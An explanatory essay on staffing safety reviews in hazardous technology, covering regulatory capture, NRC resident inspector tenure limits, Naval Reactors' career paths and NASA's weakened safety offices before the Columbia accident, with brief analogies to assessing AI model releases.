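# Moving engineers between building and safety roles: careers, standing and independence

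## What does it mean to rotate engineers between building and assessing?

Organizations that make dangerous technology, such as nuclear reactors, spacecraft and weapons, employ some engineers to design, make and run it and others to check that work. Rotation is the planned movement of staff between jobs for limited periods, called tours. An organization may move engineers between building and checking because people who have built a system know where its weaknesses are likely to be. It may also move checkers around because anyone who stays too long in one place may go easy on the people there. These two reasons for rotation often call for opposite arrangements.

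### Building roles and assessing roles

An engineer in a building role designs, makes or runs the system and is responsible for delivering it. An engineer in an assessing role reviews, tests, inspects or approves what other people have built.

A boiler's safety valve opens to let out steam before the pressure can burst the vessel. One engineer designs the valve and another decides whether the design is acceptable. Under a version of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code published by the Wisconsin Legislature, an outside designee of the society could reject a valve design, or require changes to it, before the valve was tested. One of the manufacturer's own employees, whom it had trained and certified, had to sign the certificate for each finished lot. Both people had assessing roles, but only the designee worked for someone other than the manufacturer. The National Board,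 a separate certifying body, also approves the designs of such devices and lets their makers stamp them with its mark.

At an AI developer, the corresponding roles are the researcher who trains a model and the person who decides whether it is safe to release. A job with "safety" in its title can be either building or assessing. For example, a researcher who writes a filter to stop a model from giving out weapons instructions is building, and someone else has to assess whether the filter works.

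US nuclear rules differ on how much distance the two roles need. *Design Control*, by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reprints for government inspectors a reactor design rule that requires different people to produce and verify a design but allows both to come from the same organization. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, includes a rule on storing spent fuel that also requires checkers to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule considerations" when those conflict with safety. NASA goes further by separating technical authority, the power to set, interpret and waive technical requirements, from responsibility for cost and schedule. It delegates this authority from the agency's Administrator down to selected individuals at its centers.

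Rules of this sort set a checker's place in the organization but not the checker's previous or next job, which is a matter of staffing.

### Six staffing patterns and three kinds of movement

| Pattern | Who does the review | What that person does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent corps | Career reviewers | Takes another assessing role |
| Builders on tours as reviewers | Engineers from building roles, for a fixed period | Goes back to building |
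| Reviewers on tours as builders | Career reviewers who have spent a fixed period building | Carries on reviewing |
| Borrowed reviewers | Working engineers on loan for a single inspection | Returns to the ordinary job when the inspection ends |
| One-way departures | Reviewers who later cross to building for good, or builders who have crossed to reviewing | Stays on the new side |
| No separate corps | Senior engineers, as part of their normal work | Keeps doing both |

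Real organizations mix these. The resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors, come close to a permanent corps. Each works full time at a particular power plant. The NRC's March 2025 policy, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, sets no limit on how many plants an inspector may serve at or on total years in the job, as long as performance stays acceptable. An inspector can therefore spend a whole career inspecting without settling at any one plant.

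A builder on a reviewing tour and a reviewer on a building tour depend on different people for their careers. The builder's future lies with the colleagues whose work they are now reviewing. Without a right of return, meaning a guarantee that someone on a tour can go back to the home organization without losing rank or pay, capable builders have good reason to refuse the tour. But the guarantee also means they know whose goodwill they will need in two years. A career reviewer who builds for a while has the reviewing office as home, so the tour can refresh their technical skill without making the builders their future employers, unless they decide to stay.

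When individuals choose to move between a reviewing body and the organizations it reviews, this is usually called the revolving door. It isn't strictly rotation, because nobody plans it, but it also carries knowledge and loyalties between the two. Another arrangement is to have no separate corps of reviewers. Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, comes closest to this. The arrangement avoids the problem of a safety department that nobody wants to join, but it makes reviewers share responsibility for getting the project built.

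People who run rotation schemes use the word "rotation" loosely. It can mean crossing between building and assessing, moving from one project or plant to the next while remaining a reviewer, as the NRC's resident inspectors do, or moving between headquarters and a site. An example of the last is the field representative, a headquarters engineer posted to a contractor's plant or a shipyard to monitor the work there. Only moving between building and assessing gives a reviewer experience of building. A transfer between plants may break up local friendships and leave the inspector as far from design work as before. A posting from headquarters brings the engineer closer to the hardware, but also into daily contact with the builders. We can learn little about one kind of move from evidence about another unless someone can show that both work through the same mechanism.

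### Standing, expertise and capture

Three outcomes matter in judging a rotation scheme. The first is standing, which is how highly colleagues and management rate a kind of work. It shows in whom they choose for the work, in pay and promotion, and in how much the work influences decisions. The second is expertise, the reviewer's ability to find what is wrong. It depends partly on general knowledge of the technology, which goes out of date in people who have not built anything for years, and partly on local knowledge of one plant or model, which takes time with that plant or model to acquire.

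A reviewer is captured when they come to serve the interests, or share the assumptions, of the people they review. Scholars of regulation often use the word more narrowly. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve it for regulation that industry repeatedly turns away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself." By that definition, an inspector who slowly comes to see everything as the plant's staff do is not captured if nobody tried to make that happen. The wider sense is more useful for designing a career path, because this drift matters whether or not anyone intended it.

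A definition of capture that doesn't require intent is also easier to abuse. Carpenter and Moss complain that observers diagnose capture from a plausible story without proving it, and this is a greater risk when they don't have to show intent. A reviewer who agrees with a builder may have checked the work and found it sound. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where outside influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive, so a weakly captured reviewer can still be worth having.

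The encyclopedia entry *Regulatory capture* (Rilinger, 2026) distinguishes material capture, which works through bribery or the revolving door, from cognitive capture, which affects how regulators perceive things and what they prioritize. For staffing purposes, it helps to divide cognitive capture into informational and social capture because the remedies differ. For example, giving reviewers their own instruments may reduce informational capture, but it will not change whom they socialize with.

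Material capture is driven by the hope of a job or money. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives as examples agencies that depend on regulated firms for funding and individual regulators who are attracted by better-paid industry jobs. It also reports that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. That figure shows how common the move had become, but not that any of the 148 softened a decision in order to make it.

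Informational capture occurs when a reviewer depends on the builder's data and lacks the time, skill or access to test it. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who describes how interest groups bury an agency in complicated material, exploiting its duty to consider every submission. An evaluator who sees only the test results an AI developer chooses to share would be in a similar position, even if both were honest.

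Social capture, which Kwak calls cultural capture, is the growth of a shared outlook. Kwak describes three routes: regulators lean toward the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people in their own social networks. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on people who aren't regulators. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. For regulators themselves, Kwak offers, among other things, an anecdote. In 2010, staff who were setting up a new consumer finance agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the agency's staff. The person, who worked for the institution's existing regulator, which kept a team on site, replied,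 "No, I'm one of you." Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome.

Differences in status can lead to capture. If builders earn more and have more prestige than reviewers, reviewers may defer to them even when they have no prospect of a job offer. Raising reviewers' standing should then make them more independent. But the obvious way to raise it is to fill assessing roles with admired builders, who already belong to the builders' group.

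### How one scheme can help and harm

When a respected builder spends two years as a reviewer, the review team gains expertise. It probably also becomes less prone to informational capture, since someone who has done the work knows which figures to distrust and which tests a team under pressure likes to skip. The reviewer's job may gain standing too, if colleagues notice that good people take it. But the reviewer has friends among the builders, and also has a material interest in the review if the tour ends with a return to the manager whose project is being reviewed. Career reviewers in a permanent corps need no favors from builders, but their knowledge of current practice becomes outdated.

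The NRC has had to balance objectivity against expertise even without moving engineers between building and assessing. Its policy defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism toward the plant. For years, its main protection was a limit on how long a resident inspector could stay at one plant, which was seven years from 1997 until September 2025 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The commissioners had asked for an analysis of how to balance objectivity against continuity of expertise, and NRC (1997) staff reported that resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past and that attrition had risen in each of the previous four years.

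By 2025 the NRC was struggling to fill its resident inspector posts. Resident inspectors live in the communities around their plants, and Hanson (2025) argued in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that making them move at least every seven years made the jobs harder to fill and to keep filled. Seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of their staffing that year, by the NRC's own metrics, though the metrics do not show how much of the shortage the cap caused. In September the commissioners raised the limit to ten years. The decision memorandum, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), gives the staffing difficulty as the reason. According to the Inspector General's office, agency staff had concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity from longer stays. They may be right, but the memorandum orders a later assessment of recruitment and retention and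 not of objectivity, so the agency will be better able to measure the change's effect on staffing than its effect on inspectors' judgment.

### What to ask of any scheme

Readers can learn much more about an arrangement from how long the tour lasts, who writes the reviewer's appraisal, who pays the reviewer, and what job comes next than from a label like "rotation" or "independent review."

A longer tour gives a reviewer more time to build local knowledge, but also more time to form attachments. Other rules can soften the effects of tour length. The NRC (2026) has resident inspectors spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and normally allows about three months of overlap between an outgoing inspector and a successor so that some local knowledge survives the change. The agency also discourages inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and requires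 them to disclose existing relationships with plant staff (NRC, *Resident Inspector Program*, 2022).

Who writes the appraisal can matter more than any of this. If the head of the project under review writes it, a short tour offers little protection. At the NRC, the inspector's line manager writes it. Every year the manager records the inspector's objectivity and considers, among other questions, whether the inspector independently verifies what the plant reports. Senior managers also ask plants for feedback, which can expose a hostile or careless inspector but also lets a plant complain about a strict one. This is presumably why the policy tells managers to determine whether adverse comments are valid.

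Pay includes both the reviewer's salary and the reviewing body's budget. A borrowed reviewer may be paid by one organization while inspecting another, or may still be on the payroll of the organization under review. On budgets, Kwak singles out the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US regulator of savings institutions, which appeared to court fee-paying institutions by promising lax regulation. Individual examiners there could have been entirely honest and still have worked for an office that needed to keep the institutions whose fees funded it.

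The next job is the easiest of the four to overlook because it comes after the tour. A reviewer who expects to work for the builder afterward has a reason to please it, while engineers who see no job after the tour have a reason to turn the post down. Along with the ten-year limit, Safford's memorandum tells NRC staff to routinely approve up to three years of full-time remote work for inspectors who finish a tour, and to train them for future positions. The stated aim of the remote work is to spare families an unnecessary move, but it may also mean that inspectors who want to stay in town no longer need a job at the plant.

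## How does the US naval nuclear program staff its inspections and reviews?

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the Navy's reactors from design to disposal. Contractors design and build most of the hardware, while engineers at headquarters set the technical requirements, rule on the contractors' proposals and inspect their work. By 2003 the program had operated for more than 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to NASA (2003), which studied it as part of a benchmarking exchange with the Navy.

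Headquarters rotates some of its engineers, sending them out as field representatives and later bringing them back. But Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the program and ran it for 34 years, thought the Navy moved its engineers around far too quickly, and he tried to keep his own people in nuclear work as long as he could.

### Why Rickover fought short tours

Rickover at first recruited mainly from the Navy's engineering duty officers, who specialize in designing, building and maintaining ships. The Navy expected these officers to gain broad experience by moving between headquarters departments and shipyards every three or four years. Krahn (1996), in *Naval Reactors (NR)*, reports that Rickover believed nobody could master a nuclear job in that time. He repeatedly asked the Navy to extend his officers' tours, and the Navy agreed.

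The extensions ruined the officers' chances of promotion, since the Navy wanted its senior engineers to have held a range of jobs. Some resigned their commissions and stayed on as civilians, and others left the program. A right to return to ordinary naval engineering would not have solved this problem, because the officers would still have been behind for promotion compared with colleagues who had spent those years in a variety of jobs.

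Rickover responded by relying less and less on that career path. By the 1960s headquarters was hiring new graduates and training them itself, and avoided recruiting experienced people from outside. Even the mathematics instructors at the program's school for ship operators were recent graduates whom Rickover had interviewed and approved. Engineers could now spend a whole career in an organization that ran its own training and decided for itself what counted as success. The drawback was that headquarters had few people who had learned to do the work differently somewhere else.

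### How an engineer becomes a reviewer

A candidate for a headquarters job has three interviews, largely technical, with senior officers and civilians from different divisions. The interviewers have no set questions. They might ask the candidate to solve a calculus problem or explain a principle of thermodynamics, then turn to hobbies or world affairs. Krahn lists intelligence, forcefulness and common sense as the qualities that counted most. The director holds the final interview and makes the decision. In Rickover's time, only something as urgent as a ship's first sea trials could take priority over a day of interviewing.

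Successful candidates commit to five years. Most technical staff start as naval officers, and after five years managers offer the best of them the choice of staying in uniform or becoming civil servants. Krahn describes the first tour, which he puts at two to five years, as a trial period. Engineers who struggle get help, but headquarters does not ask those who keep failing to stay. Headquarters therefore uses the first tour to select permanent staff, and most recruits have no earlier job to go back to.

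Engineers begin training at once, with an introductory course that senior staff teach during the first six months. After six to twelve months they go full time to the Bettis Reactor Engineering School, run by one of the program's two design laboratories. The course Krahn describes covered subjects from nuclear physics to materials science and ended with the design of a naval reactor. Students also had to do the safety calculations and show that their reactor would shut down safely with one control rod stuck out of the core. They then worked shifts for three weeks at a prototype plant and spent two weeks at a shipyard.

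This schooling gives every reviewer some experience of designing a reactor before they judge anyone else's design. It provides much less experience than years in a design office would, but headquarters can give it to everyone without sending them to work for a contractor. Working engineers from the contractor-operated laboratory did most of the teaching. This kept the material up to date, but it was also a weakness, because future reviewers learned good practice from an organization they would later review.

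Back at headquarters, the engineer works toward signature authority, the right to approve proposals on the program's behalf. It comes in levels, and before juniors receive it, senior engineers examine them on the principles behind their work and on what their decisions would mean for ships at sea. An approval can change the fleet's operating procedures or the plant itself, so Krahn treats signature authority as the second-highest qualification, below a job that reported directly to the admiral.

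According to NASA's team, the engineer who handles a contractor's proposal drafts the reply and circulates it to the other interested sections. Each reviewing engineer must be satisfied that the action is right in their own discipline and suitable overall. If the engineers and their section heads can't agree, the objectors write a dissent and the director decides. The director also receives a pink copy of every letter when the engineer first circulates it, and can put the letter on hold. Most engineers at headquarters therefore constantly review colleagues' work and have their own work reviewed.

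### Field posts and audits as prizes

In 2003 headquarters had about 380 staff, 300 of them engineers. Around 240 more people worked in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and other contractors' sites, so nearly four in ten of the program's own staff worked at the sites they oversaw. Each of the two design laboratories had about 70 field staff, and each shipyard had between 6 and 20. The field staff oversaw much larger organizations; the two laboratories alone employed about 5,500 people.

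Field staff at a shipyard can arrive unannounced on any of the three daily shifts and stop an unsafe operation. For less urgent problems, they file a deficiency report, and the manager responsible must reply with a plan to correct the problem. At the laboratories, the reply is due within one week.

The field representative who heads one of these offices is an experienced headquarters engineer. Candidates need an outstanding record in their specialty. They then spend time in each of the important headquarters divisions, and then one to two years as an assistant at a field office, where they take written and oral examinations on that site. They need the endorsement of that office's representative before they can head an office of their own. Krahn gives no fixed length for the posting, but says that everyone understood it to be limited, and that "after a successful tour a senior management job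 could be expected."

Krahn recalls that engineers competed for these posts and saw them as a clear mark of distinction. Being chosen for an audit of a contractor or shipyard, or for a team examining reactor safety aboard a ship, was also a sign that an engineer had "made it." Several features of the program seem to have given inspection this prestige, which it does not automatically have.

Managers gave inspection and review work to people who had already proved themselves in technical jobs, so being chosen was evidence of ability. Headquarters also had no large safety department where it could send weaker engineers. The work also brought people to the director's attention. About 20 senior headquarters staff take part in each shipyard's evaluation every two years, and the director personally presents the findings.

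Auditors also have authority over what they audit. The engineer responsible for a technical requirement is expected to join the audit of whether a site meets it. NASA's team contrasted this with sending an "auditor with a checklist" who may not understand the requirement. Headquarters has similar authority over the fleet. Officers about to command nuclear-powered ships first take a three-month course there. Senior engineers, some of them civilians, teach and examine the officers, and those who fail do not take command.

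The promise of a senior job afterward probably mattered most. Krahn writes that most of the top managers had worked in the field, and NASA's team found that heads of field offices often returned to fill the highest posts. Neither gives numbers, so we can't tell how many representatives came back to an ordinary job, or whether working in the field made people better managers or those sent there would have been promoted anyway.

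The path back to headquarters also gives representatives a reason to stay independent of the site, because their next job depends on the director, not the contractor. The director can check on them through private conversations with the heads of field offices, held at least every two weeks, and through letters that the heads' technical assistants send every two weeks. In these letters, the assistants could report a representative who had grown too friendly with a shipyard.

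Lower-ranking field staff may have different incentives. Most of those at shipyards are naval officers who once operated reactors as enlisted sailors. Many are probably limited duty officers, specialists whom the Navy commissions from the enlisted ranks. The Navy's career chart for them, MyNavyHR's *LDO 6200 Nuclear Power* (2025), lists deputy shipyard commander as a post for captains. An officer who monitored a yard and later took such a post would have moved from an assessing role to a building one, though the chart does not show how often this happens.

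### The officers who examine the ships

The Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board tests the crews that operate the reactors. It visits each ship once a year, usually for two or three days. Members oversee written examinations for the whole engineering department, review its records, interview some of the crew and watch them respond to simulated emergencies. The director of the nuclear program sets the standards. The board reports in parallel to the ship's superior command and to Naval Reactors, so a commander who needs the ship at sea is not the only one who learns of a poor result.

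According to NASA, the board has four to seven members, including one or two senior officers who have already commanded a ship. This is much closer to rotation between building and assessing than anything at headquarters, because people who have run a ship spend a tour judging how others do it.

Members' later careers are harder to trace. According to *ADM Frank Caldwell, USN*, a biography from the defense industry association NDIA, Caldwell served on the Pacific Fleet's examining board, later became the Navy's inspector general and eventually led the nuclear propulsion program. He had also been the engineering officer of a submarine. So an officer can serve on the board and still reach the top of the program. But one admiral's biography can't show what usually happens to members, because those whose careers stalled are much less likely to have one published.

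Members who return to the fleet may serve beside or under officers they once examined. Standards set outside the fleet should reduce the temptation to go easy on those officers, since a member can't quietly lower the pass mark. Some temptation remains, because members still have to judge how well a crew performed in a drill.

Rickover's dislike of short tours did not extend to the ships. Crews stay with a plant for two or three years at a time, and nuclear-trained surface officers alternate between conventional ships and the reactor plants of aircraft carriers, according to MyNavyHR's *Surface Warfare Officer*. Some operators also do a shore tour at headquarters, in a section that reviews substantial changes to how crews operate the plant. The program thus combines operators on fairly short tours, who know how the plant behaves at sea, with career engineers who set the requirements and keep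 its institutional memory.

### Embedded safety or independent authority?

In the summer of 2003, two official studies held up Naval Reactors as an example for NASA but drew different lessons from it. NASA's benchmarking team concluded in July that the program had built safety so thoroughly into everyone's work that it did not need a separate safety or quality office. The program's own staff described it the same way. Mosquera (2004), in the slides *Technical Culture & Safety*, argued that a safety mentality must be pervasive and "not the main purview of an oversight group."

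The other study, published in August, was the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It presented Naval Reactors as a model of technical authority independent of program managers.

The board's description fits the levels below the director. Naval Reactors has project officers, who are responsible for the plant on a particular class of ship, and technical section heads, who are responsible for areas such as valves or reactor physics. The lead technical section head decides a technical issue after consulting the project officers, and disagreements go to the director. On the Space Shuttle, the program manager made these decisions. Engineering and safety directors could advise and appeal but could not veto them.

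The two lines of authority meet in the director, though, who is responsible for both the whole program and its safety. NASA's team therefore judged that Naval Reactors was organized more like the Shuttle program than like the Navy's separate program to prevent submarine flooding, in which a chief engineer outside the project holds the technical authority. The Columbia board advised putting technical authority outside the program, which Naval Reactors does not do.

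The program depends heavily on its director, a four-star admiral who serves an eight-year term, the longest chartered term of any US military post. A director with an eight-year term is more likely than one on a three-year tour to still be in the job when a shortcut causes trouble. The director also has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy, which makes it harder for other admirals to apply pressure. But if the director is wrong, engineers have few other places to take a disagreement.

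Naval Reactors has a safety specialist among its 25 section heads. The Reactor Safety and Analysis Director manages no part of the plant and has no responsibility for a project's schedule or budget. This director's section produces the formal safety analyses, keeps up with civilian reactor rules and comments on other sections' proposals. Its vote counts the same as any other section's, and it must take unresolved disputes to the director of Naval Reactors, as the others do. NASA's team rated the Reactor Safety and Analysis Director 2 on a scale of independence it devised, which runs from 0, for a project manager's own checkers, to 5, for an outside body with its own funding and reporting line.

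The program gets little outside review. The NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety assess new reactor designs, and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has carried out some reviews. The most thorough took 14 months in the early 1990s. Its auditors had unrestricted access to people and records at the program's laboratories and sites, and found "no significant deficiencies." They also counted 919 formal audits by field offices at the laboratories over three years, and nearly all the problems recorded in them were minor. This is better evidence than the program's descriptions of itself, but such reviews happen only occasionally.

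NASA's team acknowledged that more independent reviewers tend to know less about the particular system. Naval Reactors has mostly chosen reviewers who know the system well, even if they are less independent.

### How much of the success comes from staffing?

Many of the favorable accounts come from people with close ties to the program. Krahn worked at its headquarters from 1979 to 1983. Crawford, who worked there from 1952 to 1963, argued in *The Demanding Customer* (1996) that a complex program needs a customer able to set requirements and judge a contractor's performance. Both papers were appendices to a government safety board's critique of technical staffing at the Department of Energy, in which a well-run nuclear program made a useful contrast. Even NASA's study was not fully independent, because the Reactor Safety and Analysis Director helped write the description of Naval Reactors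 and verify the comparison with the Shuttle. People with such ties are well placed to describe the procedures accurately, but less well placed to find out whether junior engineers feel free to dissent.

NASA's team noted that the reactors also have large safety margins and respond slowly when something goes wrong, so a failure is unlikely to lead quickly to major damage. On the Shuttle, a failure could turn into a catastrophe before anyone had time to act. The same mistake by a reviewer would therefore do less harm at Naval Reactors. But the program's engineers demanded those margins, so they deserve part of the credit for the safer design.

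Stable work and the way contractors are paid also make it easier for engineers to insist on a costly repair than it would be at a company racing its rivals. The main contractors receive their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, which removes one reason to hurry. The two laboratories work only for the program, and many contracts go to a single supplier without competition. These conditions also make it difficult to say how the same people would behave under commercial pressure.

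The program's best-known recent failure was cheating on examinations at the nuclear training command in Charleston, South Carolina. Senior admirals told reporters about the allegations in February 2014, in a briefing that the Department of Defense (2014) transcribed. The suspects were experienced reactor operators who had returned to Charleston as instructors in the normal course of their careers and had to requalify, the Press Herald reported. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) describes a file of past examinations and answers that had circulated for at least seven years. The Navy expelled 34 sailors and opened criminal investigations into ten cases. It implicated 78 sailors in all, as PBS reported, but believed that the cheating was confined to one unit and that commanding officers had not known about it. An earlier scandal, in 2010, involved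 the submarine USS Memphis.

The Charleston cheating involved enlisted instructors, not the headquarters engineers whose careers Krahn describes, and there is no sign that it damaged a reactor. Still, it is awkward for a program that relies so heavily on examinations to judge competence. Naval Reactors keeps field staff at its training reactors and evaluates training sites every two years, according to the schedule NASA described in 2003. If that schedule still held, about three evaluations took place while the file of answers was circulating. Frequent inspection by capable people evidently did not prevent the cheating.

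A less dramatic case shows the effect of having so little outside oversight. In 2015 an employee raised concerns about how the program documented the safety of its nuclear facilities, then resigned and complained to the Department of Energy's inspector general. The inspector general's audit, *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016), found nothing to suggest that safety policies were inadequate and upheld only part of one of three allegations. But it also found that in 2011 the program had identified several major differences between its practices and the federal nuclear safety rules, and had dealt with only two of them by 2016. Managers had put off further work until 2017 because of higher priorities.

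The program was not breaking the federal rules, because they expressly exempt it and the law lets its director set the standards. The program had concluded from its own analysis that its existing practice was at least as safe as following those rules word for word, which may well be correct. But the people who identified the differences between its practice and the rules also decided how urgent those differences were, and the inspector general could only suggest that they finish the work.

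### Staffing since 2024

Headquarters engineers' training has changed little. *Shipyard hosts Naval Reactors employees during two-week orientation program for new engineers* (Maxfield, 2024) describes five engineers who visited Puget Sound Naval Shipyard in February 2024 after finishing the reactor school. The course now lasts five months, and engineers begin their training program about a year after joining. They still go on to visit shipyards and prototype plants.

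More recent evidence on retention concerns sailors. *Navy may shorten some at-sea tours to aid retention* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Navy met more than 99 percent of its re-enlistment goals in 2025 but still had gaps in important posts. The Navy was considering shorter tours at sea to keep people, whereas Rickover had lengthened tours at headquarters and lost some of his officers as a result. The two policies are compatible because long tours at sea wear people out in a way that long desk tours in Washington do not.

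Oliverio (2026) reported in *Navy's billet-based advancement shift leaves nuclear sailors on separate path* that in August 2026 the Navy was extending its latest promotion reform, which ties promotion to particular posts, to 14 enlisted specialties. Nuclear sailors stayed on a separate path with its own quotas. None of this recent evidence covers how many headquarters engineers stay after their first five years, the figure that would best show whether the long careers Rickover wanted are still common.

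## Why did safety careers at NASA lose standing, and what was done about it?

Engineers at Naval Reactors competed for inspection work, but safety work at NASA had relatively low standing by the time the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that "careers in safety have lost organizational prestige."

That remark is one clause in a passage about staff cuts and outsourcing, and the board did not back it with figures on pay, promotion or recruitment. But the board's history of NASA's safety offices largely explains why capable engineers would have chosen other work. NASA kept setting up safety offices and leaving them dependent on the programs they were supposed to check.

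### Safety offices after the Apollo fire

In its early years NASA had hardly any separate safety staff. The human spaceflight program briefly funded a headquarters office for reliability and quality, but the office was gone from the organization charts by 1963. After that, contractors and project offices mostly assessed the risks of their own work.

In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule during a ground test. In response, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers that still reviews NASA's safety. Congress also required separate safety offices at headquarters and at each of NASA's human spaceflight field centers. NASA hired Jerome Lederer, then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, to build a program in system safety. System safety engineers look for accidents that could arise from how a system's parts work together, even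 when each part meets its specification.

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld (2004), in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, question whether NASA's engineers ever fully accepted system safety. They cite research by Howard McCurdy showing that many employees resented the outside oversight that followed the fire. If so, system safety may never have had much prestige to lose. Yet the same paper describes early NASA as a place where people argued vigorously about risk and expected colleagues to speak up, which suggests that engineers could care a great deal about safety while thinking little of the safety department.

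The new offices also depended on the programs they oversaw for funding, and this did not change until the next fatal accident.

### Challenger and the reforms of 1986

The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the President, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program." The night before the launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about the cold weather and discussed it with NASA managers in a teleconference, but no system safety engineer took part. The commission concluded that a properly staffed and supported safety organization might well have avoided the communication problems behind the decision to launch.

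The commission told NASA to appoint an associate administrator for safety, reliability and quality assurance who would report directly to the head of the agency, have direct authority over safety throughout NASA and have enough staff to exercise it. Administrator James Fletcher set up the office that July and abolished the post of chief engineer, whose holder had been responsible for overseeing safety. The new associate administrator promptly began studies of shuttle anomalies, overtime and shortages of spare parts.

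According to the Columbia board, though, the associate administrator never received the direct authority that the commission had asked for. Safety staff elsewhere in the agency still relied on programs and centers for their funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization," because the centers' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The office suggested that most of NASA's own safety managers wanted central funding. NASA still had not introduced it by 2003.

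### Cuts and outsourcing in the 1990s

In the decade before the Columbia accident, the shuttle program's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. This hurt the whole program, but some people thought the safety staff in particular had grown too large after Challenger. A 1995 review known as the Kraft report called the shuttle "about as safe as today's technology will provide." It recommended that NASA "restructure and reduce" its safety, reliability and quality assurance work, and dismissed people who had raised safety concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy." The report probably discouraged ambitious engineers from moving into safety.

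The following year NASA began handing the shuttle's operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor took over what NASA called "oversight," the direct checking of production and safety. NASA kept "insight," which meant following the work through reviews and metrics. NASA cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones filled their positions, including some in management. NASA now relied on the contractor to find and solve problems, and had fewer people who knew the hardware well enough to disagree with the contractor.

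The damage took time to show. In November 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the new contract and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, NASA chartered the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, which found that the safety organization was not independent enough and that the program was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk.

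In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation reported that NASA still had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" to certifying a flight, with NASA and the contractor holding the other two. Outside reviewers had been telling NASA much the same thing since 1986.

### Why the reviewers had so little power

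Each NASA program bought safety services from the safety office at a center, so the program's manager could decide how much checking to pay for. The office depended on this business. As the Columbia board put it, programs "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them." Each program could also adapt NASA's safety standards to suit itself. The manager of the shuttle program was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one person. At times, a single system safety engineer supported an entire center.

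At Johnson Space Center in Houston, the chief of the safety office's Space Shuttle Division held four roles by the board's count, and could speak for the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at critical points in the safety process. The chief advised the shuttle program on safety but also ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch, and so had to independently assess their own activities. An engineer who rotates between building and assessing does only one of these jobs at a time. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, managers had put safety staff inside the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight. The board worried that quality inspectors there would become too "familiar" with the programs they oversaw.

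Reviewers also lacked the means to check the program's technical arguments, so they could either approve analyses they could not repeat or argue in committee against people who almost always had more information. The board contrasted this with the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies rocket launches for the US Air Force. Aerospace had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and worked without schedule or cost pressure.

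The board reported that 2.9 percent of the Air Force's expendable rocket launches failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial ones, and credited the corporation's reviews with greatly reducing engineering errors. The reviews probably don't explain the whole gap, since the two groups may have used different rockets and their customers may have paid for different amounts of testing. Still, a reviewer with a laboratory can run tests as well as ask the builder for more information.

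NASA had also put system safety inside quality assurance, the function that checks whether work meets its specifications. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write that quality assurance is often one of the lower-prestige groups in an engineering organization. Putting system safety there kept its engineers away from the people who designed the shuttle and limited their influence on design decisions. They add that colleagues often stigmatized or ignored system safety engineers and sometimes ostracized them. Some of their information comes from current and former NASA system safety engineers, who knew how colleagues treated them but also had grievances.

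### How the shuttle program took over its safety panel

In 1981 NASA set up the Senior Safety Review Panel, later called the System Safety Review Panel, to review newly discovered hazards in the shuttle and the technical case for considering each one closed. The safety office was responsible for the panel, whose original members and chair came from the safety organizations associated with the shuttle.

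The shuttle program first asked to have some people advise the panel. After a few years the program's representatives became members, and eventually they began to take leading roles. By 2000 responsibility for the panel had passed from the safety office to the shuttle program. Program representatives outnumbered safety engineers, and a member of the program office had replaced Johnson's safety manager as chair, which violated a NASA-wide rule on who could chair such boards. A proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes caused an uproar, and NASA dropped it.

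Adding program representatives to the panel was a sensible first step, because the panel needed people who knew the hardware. But the newcomers represented the program under review, and nothing limited how many could join or how long they could stay. A rule reserving the chair and a majority of votes for people outside the program would, if enforced, have let the panel use the newcomers' knowledge without giving them control.

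The change of control also limited the panel to "out-of-family" problems, meaning those outside NASA's previous experience. The program classed foam loss from the shuttle's fuel tank as "in-family" because it had happened so often. A piece of that foam struck Columbia's wing during launch and caused the accident. The original panel might not have prevented it, since foam had been coming off for about 20 years and every fix NASA tried had failed. But an independent panel could at least have asked why the shuttle was still flying with the problem.

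### Was the problem standing, money or authority?

NASA's safety staff lacked all three, so it is hard to tell how much harm their low standing did by itself, though a few episodes help to separate the effects.

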